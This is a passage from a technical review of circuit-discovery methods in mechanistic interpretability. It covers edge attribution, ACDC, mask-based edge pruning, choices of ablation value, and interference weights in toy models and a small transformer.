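Each of these scores measures the effect of removing one interaction while everything else stays in place. In the three-feature network, removing two harmful weights together helped less than the sum of their separate effects.

Redundancy is a more serious problem for an explanation. Suppose two edges each add 6 to the attention score of one position, and the only other position has a score of zero. With both edges in place, the first position gets nearly all the attention. Removing either edge leaves a score of 6 and lowers that position's share by only a quarter of a percentage point, so both edges seem unimportant. Removing both lowers the share to 50%. A researcher who deletes every low-scoring edge would delete both and lose the behaviour.

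Interactions can also be large individually but have little combined effect. The newline feature in the one-layer model receives strong input from the token's position both directly and through attention. These two inputs almost cancel, and their sum is nearly constant across the text. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive weights would wrongly conclude that position determines when the feature fires.

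In the Taylor series, these joint effects are the terms that combine changes to two different components, δᵢᵀ*H*ᵢⱼδⱼ. Zhang and Wang leave them out because the number of Hessian products needed grows with the square of the number of components. The small transformer's 331 million virtual weights form about 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and some effects involve three or more weights. Pruning algorithms avoid computing all these effects by measuring again after each deletion or by adjusting all the on/off switches together.

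## Choosing what to keep and what replaces the rest

After scoring the interactions, researchers still have to decide how many to keep, whether to measure again after each deletion, and what a later part of the network should receive in place of a missing connection. Each decision affects the resulting circuit, even for the same model and task.

Most experiments on these questions use GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,000 edges between its attention heads and MLP layers. The most common task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. A corrupted prompt changes only the names in the sentence, so the right answer changes too.

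### Cutting off a ranking

The quickest way to get a circuit is to rank the edges by score and keep the top *k*. Michel, Levy and Neubig did this for attention heads in 2019. They put a multiplier on each head's output, measured the head's importance by the size of the loss gradient with respect to that multiplier, and kept only the top-ranked heads.

If the scores have signs, ranking them by absolute value puts the edges with the largest effects first, including harmful ones. This suits a researcher who wants a close copy of the model. Ranking by signed value puts the most helpful edges first, and the resulting circuit may do the task better than the full model.

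The top *k* edges also have to form connected paths. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from a layer-5 head to the output but none of the edges into that head. If the missing edges carry values from the corrupted prompt, the head computes exactly what it computed on that prompt, so its outgoing edge contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backwards from the output. They repeatedly add high-scoring edges that lead into parts already in the circuit, then remove anything left unconnected.

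The scores all come from the intact network, so an edge that becomes important only after another has gone keeps its low score.

### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC measures again after every deletion. It starts with the complete graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn and passes the corrupted value instead. If *G* is the full model, *H* the current subgraph and *H*⁻ the subgraph without the candidate edge, the edge goes permanently when

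KL(*G* ‖ *H*⁻) − KL(*G* ‖ *H*) < τ.

ACDC keeps an edge if removing it would raise the KL divergence from the full model's output by at least a threshold τ, so τ controls the size of the circuit. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a run by Conmy and colleagues with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. With τ at about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some from heads that the earlier researchers had not reported.

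The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. A thousand deletions that each add 0.001 nats would all pass a threshold of 0.05, and together they would move the circuit one nat away from the model. The order of deletion also matters because each test depends on which edges have already been removed. In a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they visited the heads within each layer in increasing order of index.

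ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. The nine-head run took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. It used 50 prompts from a single template and a simplified graph that didn't separate each head's query, key and value inputs. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

### Learning all the switches together

The alternative is to give every part or edge a switch and train all the switches at once, leaving the model's weights fixed. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021, training switches this way to test whether a subnetwork retained linguistic information that a simple classifier could read. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuit discovery by dropping the classifier, training on KL divergence and replacing removed parts with corrupted values. The adapted method has switches only on nodes, so it keeps every edge between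 two nodes that it keeps.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on edges. Let *y*ⱼ be the output of part *j* on the clean prompt, *y*′ⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt, and *m*ⱼᵢ the switch on the edge from *j* to *i*. Part *i* then receives

Σⱼ [*m*ⱼᵢ*y*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ⱼᵢ)*y*′ⱼ].

A switch at 1 passes the clean value, a switch at 0 passes the corrupted one, and anything in between passes a blend. A typical training objective adds a penalty for size to the task loss:

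minimise KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ P(*m*ⱼᵢ ≠ 0).

The sum is the expected number of edges that are at least partly open, and a larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Gradient descent cannot train a strict on/off switch, because a small change in the underlying parameter either leaves the switch where it is or makes it jump. The usual solution, called a hard concrete switch, makes the setting random. Each switch has one trainable number *a*. At every training step, the program draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

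*s* = sigmoid(⅔ ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + *a*),

*m* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1)).

The second line stretches *s* slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips the excess, so the switch can be fully open or fully closed. At *a* = 0, about 95% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1. At *a* = −4, the switch is exactly 0 in about 92% of draws, and at *a* = 4 it is exactly 1 just as often. Between these limits, *m* changes smoothly with *a* at a rate of 1.2*s*(1 − *s*), so the gradient of the task loss can reach *a*. Clipped draws pass no gradient from the task loss, but the penalty always has one because P(*m* ≠ 0) is a smooth function of *a*.

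The gradient of the loss with respect to a switch is (*y*ⱼ − *y*′ⱼ) · ∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient at the input of part *i*. This is the EAP score with its sign reversed. EAP computes it once in the intact network, whereas mask training recomputes it at every step in a partly pruned network. The random draws also move the network away from the clean point, so training can use KL divergence from the start.

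Edge Pruning extends this approach by giving each part its own blend. This takes more memory, because the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running total as the residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the fixed λ with a target sparsity that rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, and they strengthen the penalty automatically when the mask's sparsity is below the target. They also give each node a switch that closes all its outgoing edges together, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge switches alone. At the end, they round every switch to 0 or 1.

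The comparison of the methods used IOI with 30 sentence templates, and each run removed about 96.6% of the edges. All runs used one H100 graphics processor.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

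Guessing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so at this size the ACDC and EAP circuits are worse than guessing. Edge Pruning takes only slightly longer on the larger dataset because its number of training steps is fixed, while EAP has to process every example. On simpler tasks, such as IOI with one template or choosing between "he" and "she", the three methods were about equally faithful until the circuits became very sparse. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG.

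### Masking weights as well as edges

An edge between two attention heads may carry several kinds of information, and an edge mask has to keep or drop all of them. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, which masks edges and individual weights together. Each edge or weight has a switch that is fully on or off, even during training. To set it, the program computes a random value *s* between 0 and 1, rounds it to 0 or 1 for the forward pass (0.7 becomes 1, for example), and ignores the rounding when computing gradients in the backward pass. This shortcut, known as a straight-through estimator, gives an approximate gradient where the true one is zero.

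DiscoGP's objective has three terms. One rewards the circuit for predicting the same label as the full model, and another penalises the fraction of weights and edges the circuit keeps. The third pushes the predictions of the complement, the network that remains when the circuit is removed, towards an even spread over the possible answers, so the complement should be unable to do the task.

In GPT-2 Small, the joint mask kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges on IOI, and the circuit chose the right name every time. Masking only the weights kept about 1.9% of them and gave 98.4% accuracy, but it left 94% of the nodes and all the edges in place, so the circuit diagram was hardly simpler than the full model's. ACDC's circuit kept 2.5% of the edges and had 51.6% accuracy, close to chance. On factual questions, DiscoGP reached 98.5% accuracy and ACDC 0.1%.

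These figures reflect differences in how removed parts were replaced as well as differences between the search algorithms. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero when they tested the circuits, whereas ACDC had chosen its edges with corrupted values in place of the removed ones, so its circuit was tested without background signals that were present throughout the search. The evidence on completeness is also mixed. On IOI, removing ACDC's circuit left the rest of the model at 50.6% and removing DiscoGP's left it at 49.2%, so neither complement could do the task. On grammatical agreement, the complement of DiscoGP's joint circuit still contained information about the answer, because it scored 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two forms.

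### Hybrids, benchmarks and a learned search

Researchers later combined fast scores with slower masks. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use EAP with a lenient cutoff to discard edges that seem unimportant, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, at about 94% sparsity, this hybrid (HAP) took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergences were almost identical, at 0.188 and 0.190 respectively. However, the second stage cannot recover an edge that EAP wrongly scored near zero, which can happen when attention is saturated. Gu and colleagues tested only one task in one model and did not tune the cutoff.

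The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, made such comparisons more systematic, with four models and four tasks. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, on a scale where the full model scores 1. Its circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a constant 1, so lower is better. A circuit that does the task better than the full model raises its CPR but also its CMD. MIB therefore gives separate scores for performing the task and copying the model, two goals that earlier work often mixed.

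For a shared task based on MIB, Nikankin and colleagues used an integer linear program to turn EAP-IG scores into a circuit. Integer linear programming is a standard way of finding the best set of yes/no choices under constraints. Here, it picks the set of at most *k* edges with the largest total score, and requires every part in the circuit to have an input and an output. It replaced a greedy search that builds backwards from the output, which can miss a strong edge behind a weak one. If the only way to use an edge with a score of 10 is through an edge with a score of 0.1, the greedy search may pick edges with scores of 0.5 instead.

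The program found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were only slightly more faithful. When it also required a minimum share of positive edges, it lowered CMD on IOI from 0.0308 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 but raised it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2. Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that the scores are not accurate enough. Adding up separate edge scores also ignores the edges' joint effects. Filtering out edges with unstable signs improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but it made CMD more than ten times worse for Qwen-2.5 on IOI.

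Another entry in the shared task, *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's switches, trained the switches for only 1,000 steps, and averaged the result with the scores of three EAP variants. Across three model-task pairs in the private test set, the average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83 for the ensemble, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the ensemble's circuits performed the tasks better but were no closer to the original model.

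In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) went back to masking nodes, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and becomes unmanageable when the nodes are single neurons. They train hard concrete switches for transformer blocks, attention heads, MLP layers and the neurons inside them, all in one run. Switching off an MLP layer also switches off its neurons. The method uses a fifth to a tenth of the memory because it doesn't have to store every part's output separately. They found that many neurons inside supposedly important components could be removed without hurting performance, which masking only whole components cannot show. However, masking nodes does not show which of the surviving parts exchange information.

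All these methods start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single pruning policy by reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small, four versions each of IOI, the greater-than task and docstring completion. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. The reward is the change in

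*w*(1 − *k*/3000) − λ max(0, τ − *f*),

where *k* is the number of edges left, *w* and λ are weights, *f* is the faithfulness and τ is now its target value. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the KL divergence divided by the divergence with every edge cut. Smaller circuits earn more, but λ is large enough to make falling below the target costly.

Khadka then applied the frozen policy to seven new behaviours. It found a 628-edge circuit for gendered pronouns with a faithfulness of 0.997, but needed 1,175 edges to reach 0.826 on a simple syllogism. After brief further training on each behaviour, the seven circuits had between 290 and 700 edges and faithfulness between 0.892 and 0.995. The policy still does not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or compute. It also depends on EAP-IG for its initial edges, so it has partly learned how to refine an existing ranking.

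### Redundant and cooperative parts

Whether a method finds a part can depend on how that part combines with others. Logic gates are the simplest examples. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, so if both are on, either one is redundant. An AND gate is on only if both inputs are on, so neither is enough alone.

There are two ways to test an input. Noising corrupts one part of the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising restores one part of the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

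| Gate | Corrupt one input in the clean run | Restore one input in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. A researcher who uses only one method will systematically miss one kind of structure.

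Repeated noising does a little better. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*). ACDC removes the first head it tests because the other keeps the output at 1, then keeps the second because removing it breaks the behaviour. Which head survives depends only on the order of testing. The gradient-based head ranking misses both heads, because the ReLU is off when both inputs are 1 and the gradient through it is zero. Averaging gradients over blends, as EAP-IG does, would help. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each head scores about 0.5.

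A better score doesn't solve the problem if the search also rewards small circuits. With a switch on each head, the OR gate's output is correct as long as the two switches add up to at least 1. The size penalty then drives one of them to 0, so the final circuit again contains only one head. It reproduces the output on these prompts but omits the model's backup. DiscoGP's complement term discourages this, because a complement that still contained the second head would perform the task and incur a penalty.

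Real models seem to contain redundancy of this kind. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points, the circuits were about equally faithful, but typically only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. They also removed single edges from finished circuits and from the full model. Some removals changed the circuit's output but not the full model's, as one would expect if pruning had already removed a backup.

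The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, are harder to classify. Gu and colleagues found that EAP missed some of the four heads at high sparsity while HAP kept them all, and they attribute the low EAP scores to cooperation. But if the heads cooperated in the AND sense, breaking any one would break the behaviour, so each should look important under noising. The low scores fit better with heads that do similar work and can partly replace each other, or with an error in EAP's linear estimate. The four heads may well be redundant with each other while cooperating with the later heads they influence.

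### What takes the place of a removed part

Each removal above also depends on a stand-in value. Zero is the simplest choice and leaves no information from the part. The mean over the dataset removes anything that varies between prompts but preserves the typical level. A value from another prompt is one that the part really produces, and if that prompt is a matched contrast, the value carries everything the two prompts have in common. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. If *L*(*c*) is the loss when the part always outputs *c*, the part's importance is

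min over *c* of E[*L*(*c*)] − E[*L*(original)].

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a part outputs 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the next part squares that output, giving 1 or 9. The loss is the squared difference from this original result.

| Stand-in | Result after squaring | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Dataset mean, 2 | 4 | 17 |
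| Value from a random prompt | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Value from a prompt of the other kind | 9 for 1, and 1 for 9 | 64 |
| Optimal constant, about 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

The part and the task are the same in every row, but the measured importance ranges from 16 to 64. A search that removed every part with an importance below 20 would drop this one under mean or optimal ablation and keep it under the other methods. Replacing the part's output with zero gives a high figure mainly because the next part doesn't normally receive zero. Replacing it with a value from a prompt of the other kind gives an even higher figure because that value is misleading as well as uninformative.

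On the data used to fit it, optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than zero or the mean, because both are constants. It also never gives a higher loss than values from random prompts, because the average loss over many constants cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. This guarantee doesn't extend to matched contrasts. If a part doesn't respond to the difference between the two prompts, its value is the same on both and its measured importance is zero. A circuit found with matched contrasts therefore explains why the model treats the two prompts differently, but can leave out parts the model needs for both.

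Conmy and colleagues show how strongly this affects real searches. They compared ACDC and subnetwork probing with known circuits. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when the method separates the circuit's edges perfectly from all others and 0.5 at chance. The list-reversal and proportion models come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so their circuits are known exactly. The reference circuits for the other three tasks were found by hand.

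| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| List reversal | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Proportion of x's | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Corrupted values do better on the three language tasks, and zeros do better in the two compiled models. But the researchers who found the manual circuits for the language tasks had mostly replaced activations with values from other prompts or with means, which gives an advantage to a search that does the same. In the compiled models, where the correct circuit is known, ACDC with zeros was perfect. Corrupted values did badly there, even though Conmy and colleagues had randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs. Without that change, ACDC would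 have missed every part that depends only on position.

The choice of replacement values also changes the size of the circuit. On the docstring task, ACDC maximised the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, using the same threshold for both kinds of replacement. It kept 98 edges with corrupted values, giving a KL divergence of 0.67, and 177 edges with zeros, giving a divergence of 3.35, so the larger circuit was much less faithful. In a small attention-only model that continues repeated sequences, however, zeros generally gave the lower loss. Conmy and colleagues were not confident why, but suggest that zeros may disable harmful components more thoroughly.

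Yu and colleagues argue that setting a removed edge's value to zero is the only strict test. They measured the cosine similarity between each edge's value on clean prompts and the value that replaced it, where 1 means the same direction. On IOI, the similarity was 0.996 for matched contrasts, 0.943 for means, and 0.597 for completely different sentences. They conclude that a "removed" edge can still pass on much of the original information. But a matched contrast is supposed to change only the names, and the part of the signal that identifies a name may be small compared with everything else, so high similarity does not by itself show that the information needed for the answer survives.

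DiscoGP's circuits nevertheless raise a question about the manual IOI circuit. DiscoGP kept every MLP layer and more of the early attention heads, while the manual study had examined only attention heads. These additional parts may supply the background that corrupted values would otherwise provide. But this cannot fully explain the MLP layers, because Haider and colleagues used corrupted values and also found every MLP layer essential for IOI.

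Optimal ablation avoids much of the damage caused by an unnatural constant, and usually lets a search remove more parts for the same loss. However, the constants are fitted to the data. GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, each writing a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so fitting a constant for every one would add about 120,000 adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, the constants may compensate for missing parts in ways the original network never did, as retraining does after ordinary pruning. Testing the circuit on new prompts would show whether the constants had merely fitted the sample, but a circuit that passed could still owe some of its performance to the constants.

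## Pruning a toy model and a one-layer language model

The circuits that researchers have extracted from GPT-2 Small consist of edges between whole attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge can carry many features. In two finer-grained studies, Anthropic's interpretability team examined individual virtual weights. In 2025, Olah and colleagues trained toy networks on circuits they had designed, so they knew which weights should exist. A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a trained transformer. Nobody knows its correct weights, but it is small enough to score every one of them.

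### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

The first toy model is a larger version of the three-feature network. It passes 100 features through 20 dimensions, and each feature is active in 2% of inputs. The intended circuit is again the identity, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights in *U* = *W*ᵀ*W* should be 1 and the other 9,900 should be 0.

The bottleneck makes this impossible and forces a minimum amount of interference. If every feature's direction has length 1, the diagonal entries of *U* add up to 100, and so do its eigenvalues. At most 20 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least 20 × 5² = 500. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all 10,000 entries. The diagonal contributes 100, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 unwanted weights, so their typical size is at least about 0.2.

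Olah and colleagues plotted a histogram of the toy model's weights, coloured by each weight's measured effect on the loss. It looked much like a histogram in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model. That histogram shows how strongly a feature for Hebrew text promotes each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is loose because the toy model's histogram pools the weights of all features, while the Hebrew one covers a single feature and uses colour to show which tokens fit the researchers' interpretation of it.

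They then trained a second copy from a different random seed, which changes both the starting weights and the sampled data, and plotted each weight in one run against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Researchers had seen a similar pattern when comparing two language models, which was one of the first hints that some virtual weights are noise.

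These resemblances are weaker evidence than they look, because Olah and colleagues deliberately stopped training early after finding that undertrained networks matched the language model better. The toy model shows only that superposition could produce the patterns in the language model. When the researchers trained the networks for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly between runs, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

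The structure depends on how often the features occur. In fully trained networks with a feature density of 0.25, the features form pentagons, with angles of 72 and 144 degrees between them. For directions of length 1, these angles give interference weights of 0.31 and −0.81, the second of which is nearly as large in magnitude as a real weight. At a density of 0.001, the features don't form such a regular pattern, but the interference weights stay below a fairly sharp upper limit.

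Correlations between features also affect the weights. In another variant, the features came in two sets of 100, and each input activated two random features from one set and none from the other. Weights between the two sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. Features from different sets never occur together, so an overlap between them doesn't hurt the network's performance on this data. Some of the largest weights therefore connect features that never interact, and reading a circuit by starting with the largest weights can be misleading.

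### When real and unwanted weights have the same size

In the basic toy model, a researcher could ignore the small weights. This doesn't work in a language model. The 2023 study included a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the feature's real and unwanted weights to the logits overlapped in size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this overlap as a reason to decompose the weights directly, but describes how to separate intended connections from interference as an open question.

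To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a more complicated circuit,

*y* = ReLU(*A* *x* + *v*),

where every entry of *v* is −0.1 and *A* is a matrix of 128 by 128 ideal weights. The matrix has eight blocks of 16 features along its diagonal. Inside a block, about one weight in ten is nonzero, with a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and everything outside the blocks is zero. The trained network has to squeeze this circuit through 16 dimensions:

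*h* = *W*₁*x*, *y′* = ReLU(*W*₂*h* + *b*).

The two matrices differ because *A*, unlike the identity, need not be symmetric. The virtual weights are the 16,384 entries of *U* = *W*₂*W*₁, and only about 205 of them correspond to a nonzero entry of *A*. Each feature is active in 30% of inputs, so about 38 active features share 16 dimensions at once, compared with two sharing 20 dimensions in the first toy model.

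Many of the ideal weights are close to zero, and training shrinks them further, so the real weights overlap with the unwanted interference weights. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that made this overlap strong. They also wanted two training runs to settle into different arrangements, without there being just two opposite solutions, and they wanted all of this to last until training converged. They met every requirement except the last, so the toy model that best resembles a language model is one that is only partway through training.

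Compressed sensing may not be able to reconstruct the ideal matrix, even if that matrix is mostly zeros. The method recovers a long list of mostly zero numbers from a much shorter list of measurements, but it requires each measurement to be a weighted sum of the original numbers. Olah and colleagues give a simple case where weights do not combine that way. Suppose a network has to double two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but has only one dimension for them. It can store them in opposite directions as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and multiply *h* by 2, which doubles both. Doubling *x*₁ alone would also need a weight of 2, so doubling *x*₂ as well adds nothing to the weight. The combined weight here behaves like the larger of the two ideal weights, not their sum.

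### How the cheap scores fare in the toy

Olah and colleagues used the toy model to test four scores that take little compute: the weight itself, expected attribution, its target-weighted version, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then measured how well each score identified the real weights. Precision is the share of selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that are selected.

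Recall was a poor measure because it treats every real weight as equally important, when a few of them account for most of the effect on the loss. Olah and colleagues replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of the loss effects of the selected weights, by which they judged the low-compute scores "much more promising". But loss gain adds up the effects of separate ablations, so it assumes that those effects do not interact. The definition of a real weight also comes from the ablations and not from *A*, so the test measures how well the low-compute scores approximate ablation results, which take more compute to obtain.

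The toy model may also understate how well the scores that take little compute work. Its inputs are independent and equally common, so all the sources that feed a given output are active about equally often when that output is on. Coactivation statistics can therefore add little to what the weight shows. They should be more useful in a language model, where many features never occur together. Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in all these preliminary results.

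Arora, Acharya and colleagues at Stanford (2026) later rebuilt the second toy model in *Matryoshka attribution*, but could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by freezing the first matrix and training the second. They then compared the quick-to-compute scores with two slower methods. The first, a relative of EAP-IG, takes the gradient at a random point between the ablated and the intact network. The second, which gives the paper its title, learns one score for every weight through a mask whose size changes at each training step.

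To set the mask at each step, the program draws a random number *k* of weights to keep and adds the same constant to every score, chosen so that the sigmoids of the shifted scores total *k*. These sigmoids are the weights' switches. With three weights scored 2, 0 and −2 and *k* = 1, the constant is about −1.11, and the switches are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With *k* = 2, they rise to 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The gradient of the loss then updates the scores. For a given set of scores, increasing *k* never lowers a weight's switch, so training produces a single ranking for every network size and needs no separate penalty for keeping too many weights.

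Both slower methods did far better than the faster scores. The gradient method was best at recovering the weights that exist in *A*, and both came close to the measured ablation effects. Arora and colleagues also objected that ablating weights one at a time misses their joint effects, so they kept the top *k* weights, set all the others to zero and measured the loss. On this test, the learned ranking was clearly the best. It also sorted the interference weights by how harmful they were, and at some sizes the pruned network had a lower loss than the intact one.

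That last result is good for a method meant to find harmful weights, but the pruned network is no longer a copy of the original. The learned method also trains directly on the quantity the test measures. Freezing the first matrix makes the interference cruder than in the original toy model, because training can no longer arrange the features to reduce it.

### Rewriting a transformer as 331 million weights

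The language model in the second study has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats, and the training loss was still falling when they stopped, so this model had not converged either.

The language model also has no normalisation layers, which most transformers contain. Normalisation rescales the residual stream by a different factor at every position, so the effective strength of a connection would depend on the context. Without it, every path from one part to another is a fixed product of matrices. Each input to the rewritten model combines one of 4,096 tokens with one of 1,024 positions, giving 5,120 possible sources. The MLP layer is replaced by 4,096 transcoder features.

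Attention needs two kinds of virtual weight, one for the query-key (QK) matrices and one for the output-value (OV) matrices. In each head, the QK matrices determine how much one position attends to another, and the OV matrices determine what information moves as a result. There are six families of weights in total, and their sizes follow from the number of sources, features, logits and heads.

| Family | What a weight connects | Weights (millions) |
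|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Current token or position to a logit | 21.0 |
| Tokens → features | Current token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| Features → logits | A feature to a logit | 16.8 |
| Tokens → OV → logits | An attended token or position to a logit, in one head | 83.9 |
| Tokens → OV → features | An attended token or position to a feature, in one head | 83.9 |
| QK | Two tokens or positions to an attention score, in one head | 104.9 |

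The table doesn't include weights from features to other features because a one-layer model has none, since nothing comes after its only MLP layer. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about these weights, whose number grows with the square of the number of features in a large model.

The transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, so Turner and colleagues add what it misses back into the logits at every position. Without this correction, the rewritten model would not reproduce the original exactly. They don't score the correction because it doesn't belong to any single virtual weight.

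### How the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes titles of academic papers in capital letters, one of which contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". Each candidate token's logit is the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the MLP layer.

The direct path contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because it is the only candidate that all three paths raise by a fair amount. For example, if each path added 2 to "E", added 4 to its own top candidate and subtracted 2 from the top candidates of the other two, "E" would end up at 6 and each of the others at 0.

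The paths are puzzling when read separately. "ely" is in lower case although everything before it is in capitals, and "ATION" would make ACETYLCHOLINATION, which is not a real term. Each path might reflect something the model learned from other contexts or might be noise, and we can't tell which from the size of its contribution.

The measured effect on the loss shows that the large direct weight between "IN" and "utions" is interference. Because "utions" never follows "IN", the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. If training could set each virtual weight separately, nothing would have pushed this one to become large. Turner and colleagues believe it is the first interference weight of this kind identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so it can't be the result of a transcoder failing to separate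 features properly.

The top weights from "IN" when sorted by effectiveness lead instead to continuations in capitals that could plausibly complete a word. "T" ranks just above "E" and is more common after "IN". The top of the list is largely the same when the weights are ranked by helpfulness.

The list has no natural cutoff, however. The sizes of the weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve. The weights' effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, with a median about 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. No gap separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

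### Large weights that help, and rankings that stay mixed

The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to its effectiveness. For the Chinese-text feature, the largest weights promote the first bytes of Chinese characters, and the strongest negative weights sensibly suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

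Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some of the feature's most harmful weights are still at the top, mixed in with helpful ones.

Effectiveness also helped explain when the newline feature fires. Turner and colleagues measured the feature's two position inputs in 271 passages and found that they nearly cancel, with a slope of −0.993 between them. The remaining position input never exceeds about 30% of the feature's firing threshold.

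The signal therefore has to come from other tokens, through attention to surrounding code such as "public" and ");". The negative weights from whitespace tokens, which rank near the top by effectiveness, increase how much of this input the feature needs.

Individual features might be unrepresentative, so the researchers also sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra coverage of the most effective ones, and measured each weight's helpfulness over a billion tokens. Weights with very low effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle range, the score could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. At the top, all the weights were helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Sorting weights by size instead gave no such consistent gap.

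This is roughly what one would expect from training. A weight that strongly affects the output and raises the loss creates pressure to rearrange the features until it no longer raises the loss, while a weight with little effect creates hardly any pressure.

### What pruning by effectiveness costs

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with those of lowest effectiveness, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. About 16 million weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero. As they removed weights beyond these, the loss rose slowly at first.

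| Density | Weights kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |
| 1% | 3.3 million | severe damage |

At every density, pruning by size hurt performance far more than pruning the same number of weights by effectiveness. This is partly because the families of weights have different units, with some weights adding to an attention score and others to a logit, whereas effectiveness is always measured in nats. But pruning by effectiveness also did better within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

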